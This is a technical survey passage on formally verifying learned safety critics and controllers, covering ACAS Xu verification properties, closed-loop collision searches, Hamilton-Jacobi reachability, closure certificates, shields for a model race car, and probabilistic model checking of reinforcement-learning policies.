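Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system picks the advice with the lowest score, so the scores act as predicted Q-values for which lower is better.

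The first property that Katz and colleagues tested is a plain threshold on one of these scores. It applies when

- the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, or about 17 kilometres,
- the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and
- the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less.

Under these conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500 for every intruder direction and heading. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits. By 2025, three tools could settle every ACAS Xu problem in the competition, including this property on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

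The system picks the advice with the lowest score, which can't be higher than the score for "clear of conflict", so the proof implies that the chosen advice also scores at most 1,500. But this is true whichever advice the system picks, so the proof doesn't show that the system will leave the aircraft on its course.

The second property covers the same inputs and requires only that "clear of conflict" is never the worst of the five options. Katz and colleagues tested it on the 36 networks that follow a turn and found counterexamples in 35. Since the first property was unresolved for only four networks, at least 31 networks have a proven limit of 1,500 on the "clear of conflict" score and also an input in the same range where that option is the worst. At such an input, all five scores are below the limit, and the system advises a turn to avoid a slow aircraft 17 kilometres away. Katz and colleagues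 report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

### Order and size

A controller that picks the action with the lowest score depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same large number to all five would break the limit of 1,500 everywhere without changing any decision. If "clear of conflict" scores 900 and a strong right turn scores 880, an error of 21 in one score can change the advice while both stay far below the limit. Proving the order of the scores is therefore more informative than proving that they stay below a limit.

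The same tools can prove that one action always beats another. To prove that a strong right turn always beats "clear of conflict", one adds an output equal to the difference between their scores and proves that it never changes sign. Bounding each score separately can fail to prove this, because the ranges may overlap even when the order never changes. For example, two scores may both lie between 0.1 and 0.7 while one is always 0.05 higher than the other.

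Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties concern the order of the network's scores. The third, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested, in under eight hours in total. The eighth property requires that, after a "weak left" and with a large vertical separation, the advice be "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input that violated this property and for which the network's advice differed from the table's. The developers planned to retrain the network to correct the fault.

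A safety filter compares a predicted Q-value with a fixed threshold, so knowing how the network ranks the actions is not enough. The ranking also does not show whether all of the actions are dangerous.

Some properties compare the network's outputs at two different inputs. One might require that the predicted risk never falls as an obstacle comes closer, whatever the starting distance. The verifier works with two copies of the network and links their inputs with a symbolic condition such as "the first distance is smaller than the second". Katz and colleagues tried this for a related property, that a small change in the input never changes the output by much. They succeeded only with small networks, because two copies have twice as many ReLUs and the inputs range over the whole domain.

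Until 2026, the competition's file format couldn't express properties that use a network more than once. The new version can, and the 2026 competition included 50 problems about monotonic behaviour in the ACAS Xu networks. These properties constrain how Q̂ changes with its inputs and don't require a threshold. They don't test accuracy, since a network that always outputs 0.01 would satisfy a requirement that its prediction never fall as an obstacle approaches.

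### Collisions in the closed loop

None of these properties requires the aircraft to avoid each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion to test whether the aircraft avoid each other.

The assumptions favour the system. The intruder and the aircraft both fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The sensors are perfect. The advice changes once a second, and the aircraft follows it immediately and exactly. A real system would have to cope with much harder conditions, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the system.

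Bak and Tran work backwards from collisions, meaning states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divide these states into 1,267,200 pieces, and for each piece they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, then go back another second. If no states remain, that collision can't happen. If they get back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system isn't yet active, they have found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

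The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so running the network once per cell gives its advice for the whole cell. Since rounding changes the system slightly, the method replays each path that ends in a collision with the original networks. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, the method repeats the analysis with a finer grid.

The first collisions usually appeared in less than a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. The paper describes four:

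- A slow aircraft gets the advice to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but can't get out of the way in time.
- An aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path.
- An aircraft flying at 964.1 feet per second collides with an intruder after starting with 75 seconds until the loss of vertical separation.
- In a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at 390.1 feet per second, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, although both values mean "directly behind". Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause.

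The first ACAS Xu property doesn't apply to any of these cases, because in each one the aircraft is too slow or the intruder is too fast for the property's input ranges. Extending the ranges wouldn't be enough, because in the first collision the system advises a turn at the earliest opportunity. A property that forbids "clear of conflict" at that point would hold, and the aircraft would still collide. Whether a turn is sufficient depends on the speeds, the distance and the advice that follows, and a check of a single output can't take any of these into account.

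Bak and Tran's random simulations found far fewer of these failures, averaging 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when the vertical separation was closing. In the same-altitude simulations, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 881.6.

The backward search can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search ruled out every collision after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft relying on it would have to round its inputs the same way.

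## Proofs that include the system's dynamics

Bak and Tran had to trace aircraft back through whole encounters, one of them more than two and a half minutes long. A proof by induction requires checking only one step ahead. If every state with a Q-value below the threshold leads to another such state, a system that starts below the threshold stays below it for as long as it runs.

The Q-value that best suits this argument is the worst-case margin, which is the largest value of h along the future path. A positive h means a violation. When the margin is exact and undiscounted, the states where it is at most 0 form an inductive invariant, as shown earlier. A learned margin is inexact and usually discounted, so the induction step needs its own proof.

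### How discounting breaks the induction

*Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) connects reinforcement learning with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method that describes the states from which a system can stay safe as the sublevel set of a value function. The paper introduced the discounted margin equation given earlier, which takes a weighted average of h(s) and the larger of h(s) and the next Q-value. This average is never below h(s), so a state that already breaks the rule always has a positive value, and only states that lead to a violation later can wrongly get a negative one.

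Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that the states with a true margin of at most 0 already form the largest region where the policy stays safe. Any states that discounting adds to this region are therefore unsafe. They train with γ = 0.9. In the earlier example, where h jumps from −1 to 1 at the violation, this discount keeps the value negative until seven steps before the violation. The system then leaves the supposedly safe set, so the induction step fails.

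Some newer discounted values keep the correct sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself instead of averaging it with h. For a fixed policy and discrete steps, with lower values safer, their idea gives

Q^π(s, a) = max{h(s), γQ^π(s′, π(s′))}

In this formulation, a violation with h = 1 that is k steps ahead has a value of γ^k, which is positive for every k. The continuous-time version is provably a contraction with a single solution. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps the sign exact, using a running cost.

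The correct sign may still be hard to learn. The discounted margins on a path that stays safe forever shrink towards 0, so every such path has a value of exactly 0. With γ = 0.9, a violation 50 steps ahead has a value of only 0.005. A small network error can hide that difference, so the learned set still needs checking.

### Two conditions on the learned Q-value

Li and colleagues train on the equation of Fisac and colleagues anyway, then prove two conditions about the finished network:

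- Constraint condition: wherever Q(s, a) ≤ 0, the state obeys the safety rule, so h(s) ≤ 0.
- Closure condition: wherever Q(s, a) ≤ 0, some action a′ in the next state s′ has Q(s′, a′) ≤ 0.

Suppose the system starts in state s₀ with an action whose Q-value is at most 0. By the constraint condition, s₀ obeys the rule. By the closure condition, the next state s₁ also has an action with a Q-value of at most 0, so s₁ obeys the rule too. The same reasoning applies to every later state. The proof holds even if Q does not equal the true margin.

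As an example, suppose a cart is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step. After each move the controller can lower the speed by 1, keep it, or raise it by 1, which are the actions a = −1, 0 and 1. (A cart at rest can't slow down further.) Stopping from speed v takes v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres. A suitable Q-value is the distance that the cart needs for this move and for braking afterwards, minus the distance it has:

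Q(d, v, a) = v + (v + a)(v + a + 1)/2 − d

If Q is at most 0, then d can't be negative, so the cart hasn't hit the wall and the constraint condition holds. Braking on the next step leaves Q unchanged, so the closure condition holds too. A cart that starts 10 metres from the wall at speed 4 and brakes at every step keeps a Q-value of 0 and stops exactly at the wall.

A network might instead learn only whether the next move hits the wall, which gives Q = v − d. This Q satisfies the constraint condition but not closure. At 5 metres and speed 4, Q is −1. One step later the cart is 1 metre from the wall with a speed of at least 3, so Q is at least 2 whatever the controller does.

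If both conditions hold, a safety filter that allows only actions with Q ≤ 0 always has at least one action available. The filtered system then satisfies G(Q̂ ≤ 0), and by the constraint condition it also satisfies G(h ≤ 0). Unlike an open-loop bound on the network's output, this proof shows that the system stays safe, provided the dynamics model is correct.

Li and colleagues call their filter model-free because it needs no model when it runs. At 10 metres and speed 4, the cart's filter computes a Q-value of 0 for braking and 4 for keeping the speed, and rejects the second without predicting where the cart will go. But verifying the filter requires a model, because the closure condition that must be proved depends on the next state.

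The proof also applies to only one threshold. For a learned network, the set of states with Q ≤ 0 can be closed under the system's dynamics even if the set with Q ≤ −0.1 is not. Anyone who tightens the threshold for extra safety has to verify the network again.

### Finding a network that passes

A newly trained network usually violates the conditions somewhere, so Li and colleagues alternate between training and verification:

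1. They train the Q-network on the discounted equation.
2. They search for violations by following gradients, and fine-tune the network on what they find. Fine-tuning raises the Q-value of the violating pair and, for a closure violation, lowers the best Q-value in the next state.
3. They train a policy network to pick the action with the lowest Q-value.
4. They ask a solver for a counterexample to either condition. If it finds one, they fine-tune on it and verify again.

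Li and colleagues replace the lowest Q-value over all next actions with a lower bound during fine-tuning and an upper bound in the final proof. They compute the lower bound with interval arithmetic. If it is positive, the true minimum is also positive, so the violation is real. The upper bound is the Q-value of the policy network's action, as described earlier. The proof therefore also gives the filter a fallback, since it shows that the policy network's action is always acceptable in the next state.

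The Q-network has two branches, one that processes the state and one that processes the state and action together. Each outputs eight numbers, and Q is the dot product of the two outputs. The network uses a product because, over a short time step, an action changes the margin by roughly the action times a factor that depends on the state. For example, steering left changes the margin a lot beside an obstacle but hardly at all in the open. Ordinary networks have difficulty representing such products. The product adds a quadratic constraint to the solver's usual mixed-integer encoding.

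Li and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary fully connected network on four tasks. The sizes below appear to be fractions of the state-action space:

| Task | Ordinary network, fine-tuned | Ordinary network, verified | Product network, fine-tuned | Product network, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a line | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 |
| Point on a plane | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 |
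| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Two-joint robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 |

Before fine-tuning, the product network marked part of the hazard as safe in every task. The verified network did not, but verification removed between a tenth and a third of the fine-tuned set. Li and colleagues also computed the true safe set for the first task, and the verified set was smaller.

The comparison clearly favours the product network, although the baseline's size is uncertain. The paper describes the baseline as having two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 6,144 parameters, but that is more than four times as many parameters as a network with those layers and at most six inputs would have.

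### Why safe sets shrink

The zeros in the table matter because a network can be "verified" trivially. If its output is positive everywhere, it satisfies both conditions because neither ever applies, but its filter would reject every action. A proof of closure therefore means little unless the size of the verified set is reported with it.

Yang and colleagues, whose method Li and colleagues extend, explain how training can produce an empty set. To repair a closure violation, training reduces the gap between the values of the next state and the current one. It can do this by raising both values, which pushes both states, and often their neighbours, out of the set. After enough repairs, the set may be empty.

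If a state obeys the safety rule and the policy moves it into a closed set in one step, adding that state leaves the set closed. Their remedy is to look for such states during training and lower their values. This is safer than lowering values at randomly chosen states, some of which really are dangerous.

Yang and colleagues verify a state value V for a fixed policy. Their closure condition requires that wherever V(s) ≤ 0, the policy's next state also has V ≤ 0. Because the policy is fixed, checking this condition requires no search over actions. However, a filter based on V must use a model to predict the next state while it runs. They verified networks for all nine of their tasks, which had two to six state variables. The verified sets covered 40% to 96% of the states from which the policy stays safe in a 100-step simulation.

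One of the nine tasks, in which a robot dog has to avoid an obstacle, shows why verification was worthwhile. In a run that ended in a violation, an earlier unverified network gave a negative value at the start and rose above 0 only later. The verified network gave positive values for the whole run.

A small verified set is safe but makes the controller overcautious. In the cart example, a set that requires twice the necessary braking distance also satisfies both conditions, but at speed 4 the cart would have to start braking 20 metres from the wall instead of 10.

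### Mapping violations instead of finding them singly

Gradient search finds violations one point at a time and can miss whole regions. When it does, the slow solver starts too early, returns a single counterexample, and training resumes. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) try to map the violations before running the solver in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. Like Yang and colleagues, they certify a state value for a fixed backup policy.

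Their program samples states, labels each by whether it violates a condition, and trains a collection of randomised decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the map consists of the boxes they consistently classify as violating. It is meant to cover a chosen fraction of the violating volume with high confidence. The program draws new states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and fine-tunes the network on the confirmed violations. The map's guarantee is only statistical, but this doesn't weaken the final proof, because the solver produces it.

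The table gives averages over three runs. "Region" is the share of safe states that the certified set covers, again judged by 100-step simulations, and "time" is the total running time.

| Task | State variables | Region, gradient search | Region, mapping | Time, gradient search | Time, mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
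| Model race car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The region grew substantially only for the robot arm. For the pendulum, the unicycle, and the cart and pole, the differences were within the variation between runs. Clement and colleagues attribute the slightly smaller region for the cart and pole to its curved boundary, which boxes fit poorly.

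Mapping had the lower average time in every comparison, but some of the averages are very uncertain. Gradient search on the robot arm took 7,955 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 10,340, so one slow run probably accounts for most of the difference. The race car result is stronger evidence for mapping because gradient search produced no certificate there.

Another test replaced the map with uniformly random samples. On the pendulum, this raised the average number of training iterations from 1,563 to 1,934. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no certificate within 5,000 iterations, while mapping needed about 2,100. This is consistent with violations becoming harder to find by chance as the number of state variables grows.

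### A verified shield on a model race car

Clement and colleagues also used their certificate as a safety filter, which they call a shield, on a one-tenth-scale car. The certificate takes as input the car's sideways distance from its path, its heading error, and the free space on its left and right. At each step, the shield predicts where the proposed steering command would take the car. If the predicted state has V ≤ 0, the car follows the command. Otherwise, a backup policy steers towards the middle of the free corridor.

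The proof is again by induction. If the car is in the certified set and the shield accepts the command, the next state is also in the set, because the shield has checked that it is. If the shield rejects the command, the closure condition ensures that the backup policy keeps the car in the set.

In a physics simulator with random obstacles, a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbed sensor readings, they ran each controller five times:

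| Controller | Runs with a collision | Average share of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 5 of 5 | 0% |
| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | 100% |
| Ordinary controller with shield | 0 of 5 | 58% |

The shield clearly helped, but five runs are too few to show that the collision rate is low. A controller that crashes in 45% of runs has a 5% chance of completing five without a crash.

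The backup policy crashed in four runs out of five, although according to the proof it alone keeps the car safe forever from any state in the certified set. Either those runs began outside the certified set, or the simulator differed from the verified model. For example, the model holds the corridor's width constant, whereas a real corridor narrows at an obstacle.

The shielded car also had protection that the theorem doesn't cover. A planner plotted paths around the obstacles, and the car braked whenever its predicted state left the certified set. The simulation therefore supports the design as a whole, but it doesn't show that the proof's assumptions held.

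With the same certificate, the physical car drove a track that was new to it. It completed one run without obstacles and avoided all six obstacles in another.

### Differences between the model and the real system

The shield's theorem assumes that the model of the car under the backup policy exactly matches the real dynamics inside the certified set. Clement and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, verify a neural network that approximates these dynamics. Such a network may be very accurate, but it won't be exact everywhere.

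The shield checks the ordinary controller's commands with separately known dynamics, so errors in the network matter only when the backup policy acts. But it acts when the ordinary controller is about to take the car out of the set, often close to the boundary. A small error there can put the car outside the set, where the proof no longer applies.

Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for model error but don't apply one. Suppose the model's next state is never more than δ away from the real one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Proving that the model's next state always has V ≤ −Lδ then ensures that the real next state has V ≤ 0. With L = 5 and δ = 0.01, the model's next state must have V ≤ −0.05. The difficult part is establishing δ, because it has to bound the model's error everywhere in the set, and a low average error on test data doesn't guarantee that.

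An exact worst-case margin can fail this stricter check. When the cart from the earlier example brakes at the last moment, its Q-value stays at 0, which leaves no room for error. Suppose the real floor is slippery and the cart slides up to half a metre further than the model predicts on each move. If it starts 10 metres from the wall at speed 4, it may travel 4.5 metres on the first move. It is then 5.5 metres from the wall at speed 3, where even braking has a Q-value of 0.5. The filter has no acceptable action, and the cart hits the wall.

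To allow for the slide, the Q-function must include an extra half metre for every remaining move. The cart then needs 12 metres at speed 4. Its first move covers at most 4.5 metres, which leaves at least the 7.5 metres that the new rule requires at speed 3. The closure condition again holds, now for every slide between 0 and half a metre.

The proof can include other disturbances, such as wind or a push, in the same way. For each possible disturbance, the resulting state must have an action with Q ≤ 0. The models that Li, Yang, Clement and their colleagues verify leave out such disturbances and have one outcome per action. If a disturbance has no upper limit, there may be no useful closed set, and the supermartingale certificates described earlier are more suitable.

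*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, starts from approximate knowledge of the dynamics. Clement and colleagues build their shield on this framework. Yang and colleagues defend their use of approximate models by saying that the mismatch with the real system doesn't affect their tasks as a benchmark, because one can treat the approximate model as the system under test. That is reasonable for comparing verification methods, but it gives no assurance about a real robot.

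A simpler gap is that the solver checks the conditions only inside a box of states, while the definitions of Li and colleagues and of Clement and colleagues assume that the next state is always in this box. If the box limits a cart's speed to 2 metres per second and the cart can go faster, the network may output a negative value outside the box, where the solver has not checked the conditions. To close the gap, one can make h positive outside the box and prove that the cart never leaves the box.

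### Certifying the value itself

The closure condition shows that a set is safe, but not that the network's values are accurate. Solanki and colleagues instead certify accuracy by proving a limit ε on the difference between the learned and true margins up to a deadline.

The solver, dReal, accepts sines, products and other nonlinear expressions, so neither the network nor the dynamics has to be piecewise linear. It works with a small tolerance, which can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs. Training reduces the largest error in each batch as well as the average, which helps the solver because a large error in a single region can spoil the bound.

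Lower values are safer. The true margin is at most Q̂ + ε, so a predicted margin of at most −ε proves safety up to the deadline. With the best error bound in the experiment, the prediction would have to be −0.243 or lower. The true margin is also at least Q̂ − ε, so a prediction above ε proves that the state is unsafe. A closed set can't prove this, because states outside it may also be safe.

Unlike the models in the closure proofs, the theory includes an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance within given limits. But its true margin is the one the best possible controller would achieve. A low value proves that some way of staying safe exists, but the learned controller may not use it. The guarantee also holds only until the deadline, whereas closure has no time limit.

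For systems with random disturbances, *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) certifies learned value functions by bounding the residual in only one direction. As with the one-sided Bellman condition, this is enough when only errors in one direction are dangerous.

### A separately trained certificate

The certificate can be a function separate from the controller's Q-value. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train a second network V together with a controller that docks one spacecraft with another. The state is the spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the speed limit becomes stricter as the spacecraft approaches the target.

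In the preliminary simulations, six of seven network designs docked in at least 99% of 4,000 runs. But the share of runs that met the safety requirement, a speed limit, varied from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to network size.

Their certificate has to satisfy three conditions, for numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most β and the spacecraft hasn't docked, V falls by at least ε on the next step.

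V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the spacecraft docks, so it can't reach α and the spacecraft can't enter an unsafe state. V also has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. The name "Lyapunov barrier certificate" combines Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles, with barrier functions, which prove that it avoids unsafe states. Closure of a low-Q set proves only safety, because a spacecraft that never moved could satisfy it.

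With a limit of 12 hours, only one of 25 attempts to train V to satisfy all three conditions succeeded. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V at a low constant in the docking zone and at a high one in unsafe states, so the network had to learn V only in the region between. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, although at 3 metres only two of five attempts succeeded.

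To cover a larger area, Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of controllers. Each new controller brings the spacecraft from further away into the region that the previous certificate covers. A chain of five controllers reached 11 metres. They report a time of about 5.7 hours, but this counts only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. Averaging over the attempts at the last stage gives 7.7 hours.

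The certificate guarantees docking but sets no useful time limit. It requires V to fall by at least ε = 0.0000001 at each step, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, whereas most of the simulated controllers docked in about 50 to 60 steps. Such a small ε also leaves little room for rounding errors. It is a tenth of the tolerance that the verification competition's organisers tried when they rescored results.

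A separate certificate can have whatever shape makes the proof easiest, while a Q-function also has to predict risk. However, a separate certificate requires an extra network that fits only one controller. Mandal and colleagues adjusted the controller and certificate together, so they verified a retrained controller rather than the original.

Such a certificate could also help with a Q-value that fails the closure condition. The states with V ≤ β include every state that the spacecraft visits before docking. If an open-loop verifier proves that Q̂(s, π(s)) ≤ τ throughout that region, the predicted Q-value stays below the threshold until the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues don't attempt this, but both steps use existing tools.

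### Small systems

All these proofs concern systems with only a few variables. The Q-networks of Li and colleagues have three to six inputs, including the action, and the spacecraft has four state variables. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. They reduced verification time by training the network to have fewer linear pieces, so the solver had fewer cases to check.

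Methods that don't use neural networks have the same limit. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) divides the state space into a grid and computes upper and lower bounds on the true value function that account for the error between grid points. Its case studies have up to five state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, a grid for five variables would have ten billion cells.

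This kind of proof can handle a robot with many sensors only if a few numbers summarise the robot's situation. In the robot dog task, the five state variables are the dog's speed and the positions of its goal and one obstacle. Yang and colleagues fitted a single network to the combined behaviour of the dog and its learned policy, and verified the value function against that network. The proof therefore includes neither the policy network nor the sensors that locate the obstacle.

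## Model checking the trained controller

A closure proof needs a carefully trained function because nobody can list the states of a continuous system. If a model has finitely many states, model checking can instead visit every state the controller can reach and check the formula there. When the environment is random, it also computes the probability that the formula holds.

### Building the chain

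The program starts from a Markov decision process, a trained policy and a formula. Users often write the process in the input language of PRISM, as a set of variables with rules for how they change. To check a bound on the predicted Q-value, the program would build a Markov chain outwards from the initial state:

1. It takes an unexplored state and runs the policy network to get an action.
2. It runs the Q-network on that state and action, and attaches the label p if the output is at most τ.
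3. It looks up the possible next states and their probabilities in the model, and adds any new states to its list.
4. When no unexplored states remain, it passes the chain to a model checker with G p or P≥0.99[G p].

COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, already does all of this except the second step. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of managing a stock of blood platelets, comes closest to that step by adding labels derived from the policy's behaviour and from analyses that explain its decisions. A label for the predicted Q-value would be a small addition, but no published study seems to include one.

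The amount of computation depends on the number of states. The size of the networks has little effect, because the program only runs them and does not analyze their neurons.

### Exact risk, state by state

The same chain gives the true undiscounted Q-value. In the terminology of *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), this value is the policy's reachability value for the set of failure states.

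Suppose a robot is going from a hall to a dock. Half the time a side door is open and the robot goes straight there. Otherwise it takes a ramp, where it has a 10% chance of sliding to the edge. At the edge it has a 20% chance of falling and an 80% chance of getting back to the ramp.

Value iteration starts by giving "fallen" a value of 1 and every other state 0. In each round, it replaces the values of the hall, the ramp and the edge, setting each state's value to the average value of the state that follows it.

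| Place | Next place | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Exact risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | ramp 0.5, dock 0.5 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0108 | 0.0109 | 0.02 |
| Ramp | edge 0.1, dock 0.9 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0216 | 0.0217 | 0.03 |
| Edge | fallen 0.2, ramp 0.8 | 0.2000 | 0.2160 | 0.2173 | 0.2174 | 0.04 |

After n rounds, each value is the probability of falling within n steps, so stopping early underestimates the risk. A second calculation that starts the same three places at 1 approaches the true risk from above. After six rounds, the two calculations show that the risk at the edge is between 0.2173 and 0.2178. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes Storm's results as accurate up to a small numerical error.

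With τ = 0.05, all three predictions pass, so G p holds if the formula leaves out failure states. However, the predicted risk for the edge is less than a fifth of the exact risk, an error that the threshold check does not detect. The predictions for the hall and the ramp overestimate the risk.

If the formula covers the fallen state, G p holds with probability 0.989, which is the probability that the robot never falls. With exact values in place of the predictions, the bound fails as soon as the robot reaches the edge, which happens in 5% of runs, so the probability drops to 0.95. Comparing the predictions with the exact values is therefore more informative than the threshold check, whether or not the formula covers the fallen state.

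Model checking the chain also gives more information than a Bellman residual. The backup at the edge is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.224, so a residual check would flag the same state. But without a discount or a time limit, the residual gives no finite bound on the error, which model checking shows is 0.177.

The exact values must measure the same quantity as the network's predictions. If the network learned a discounted risk, one can add a "stopped" state to the chain, add a transition to it from every other state with probability 1 − γ, and multiply the original transition probabilities by γ. With γ = 0.99, the risk at the edge is still 0.215, so discounting doesn't explain the network's prediction of 0.04.

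A safety critic trained on one particular policy must also be checked against values computed for that policy. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests explanations written by language models against action values that assume optimal behaviour after the first action. Those values would be the wrong reference for such a critic.

Training cannot remove some gaps between a network's predictions and the exact risks. In *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, the policy receives only an observation, while the chain keeps the full state. A network given only that observation must make the same prediction for every state that produces it, even if the states' exact risks differ.

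A safety filter also needs accurate predictions for actions that the policy wouldn't choose. The exact risk of such an action is the average of the next states' values, but those states may not be in the chain. The program then has to add them and follow the policy from there.

None of the studies below compares a learned Q-value with the exact one. The grid experiment by Abate, Contro and colleagues used exact values from the start.

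### A chain estimated from episodes

Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 6 by 6 grid while an adversary tried to collide with it. The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. An episode ended at the goal, at a collision or after 100 steps. The hardest adversary was also a Q-learning agent.

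Three defences were tried, and PRISM was used to check three properties of each resulting agent: whether it keeps returning to the goal with probability 1, how likely it is to reach the goal within 100 steps, and how likely it is to ever reach the goal.

| Defence | Collisions per episode | Goal again and again | Goal within 100 steps | Goal ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | no | 0 | 0 |
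| Extra reward based on distance to the goal | 0.05 | yes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Extra reward based on past collisions at each location | 0.30 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Second-best action if the best leads to the adversary | 0.00 | no | 0 | 0 |

All three properties concern the goal, and none covers collisions. The last agent avoided almost every collision but failed all three properties, because it kept away from the adversary instead of reaching the goal.

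The chain is also weak evidence. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues built it over 100 episodes after training, using the Q-function to work out how likely each move was. If a chain relies on observed moves, a move that happens on 1% of visits has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 visits. Their chain's states are the agent's 36 possible positions and don't include the adversary's, although the agent's next move depends on where the adversary is.

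The results for the second agent suggest that this matters. The agent can't be certain to reach the goal if about 5% of its episodes end in a collision. It also earned an average of about 23 per episode during training. A successful episode earns at most 91 and a failed one at most −100, so at least 64% of episodes must have reached the goal within 100 steps, assuming the reported rewards leave out the extra reward. PRISM calculated 10%, which may be correct for the chain, but the chain doesn't seem to describe the agent.

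The agent's Q-function determines its moves, but the study checks only positions and never the Q-values.

### Policies that choose at random

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, take the transition probabilities from a model instead of estimating them. Their method is for policies that pick actions at random. It follows every action the policy might pick and weights each transition by the probability of that action. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2, that action contributes 0.06 to the chance of reaching B.

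They compared this with a faster method that follows only the likeliest action in each state:

| Task and question | Likeliest action only: states | Result | Time | All actions: states | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 123 | 0.7 | 2.5 s | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 | 0.0 | 146 s | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 s | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

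In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0 when the true probability is 1. The difference is probably so large because there is no time limit, so even a small risk makes failure certain eventually if it keeps recurring. The shortcut is still the right method for a controller that always takes the most likely action after training.

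Gross and Spieker also checked each model without the policy, and every result was 1.0. This is a bound over all possible policies, so it doesn't describe the trained policy.

Later studies apply the same method to other kinds of policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) builds the chain by asking a language model for an action in each state. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, verified three quantum policies and three ordinary ones under four models of hardware noise, and found that noise sometimes improved a policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes one input at a time from the policy network and verifies it again, which shows how much the patient's probability of survival depends on that input. All these studies check which states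 the system reaches rather than a predicted Q-value.

### Too many states

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. The Avoidance task, which has one agent and two moving obstacles on a grid, has 15,625 states. This equals 5⁶, which matches six coordinates with five values each. A third obstacle would add two coordinates and raise the total to 390,625.

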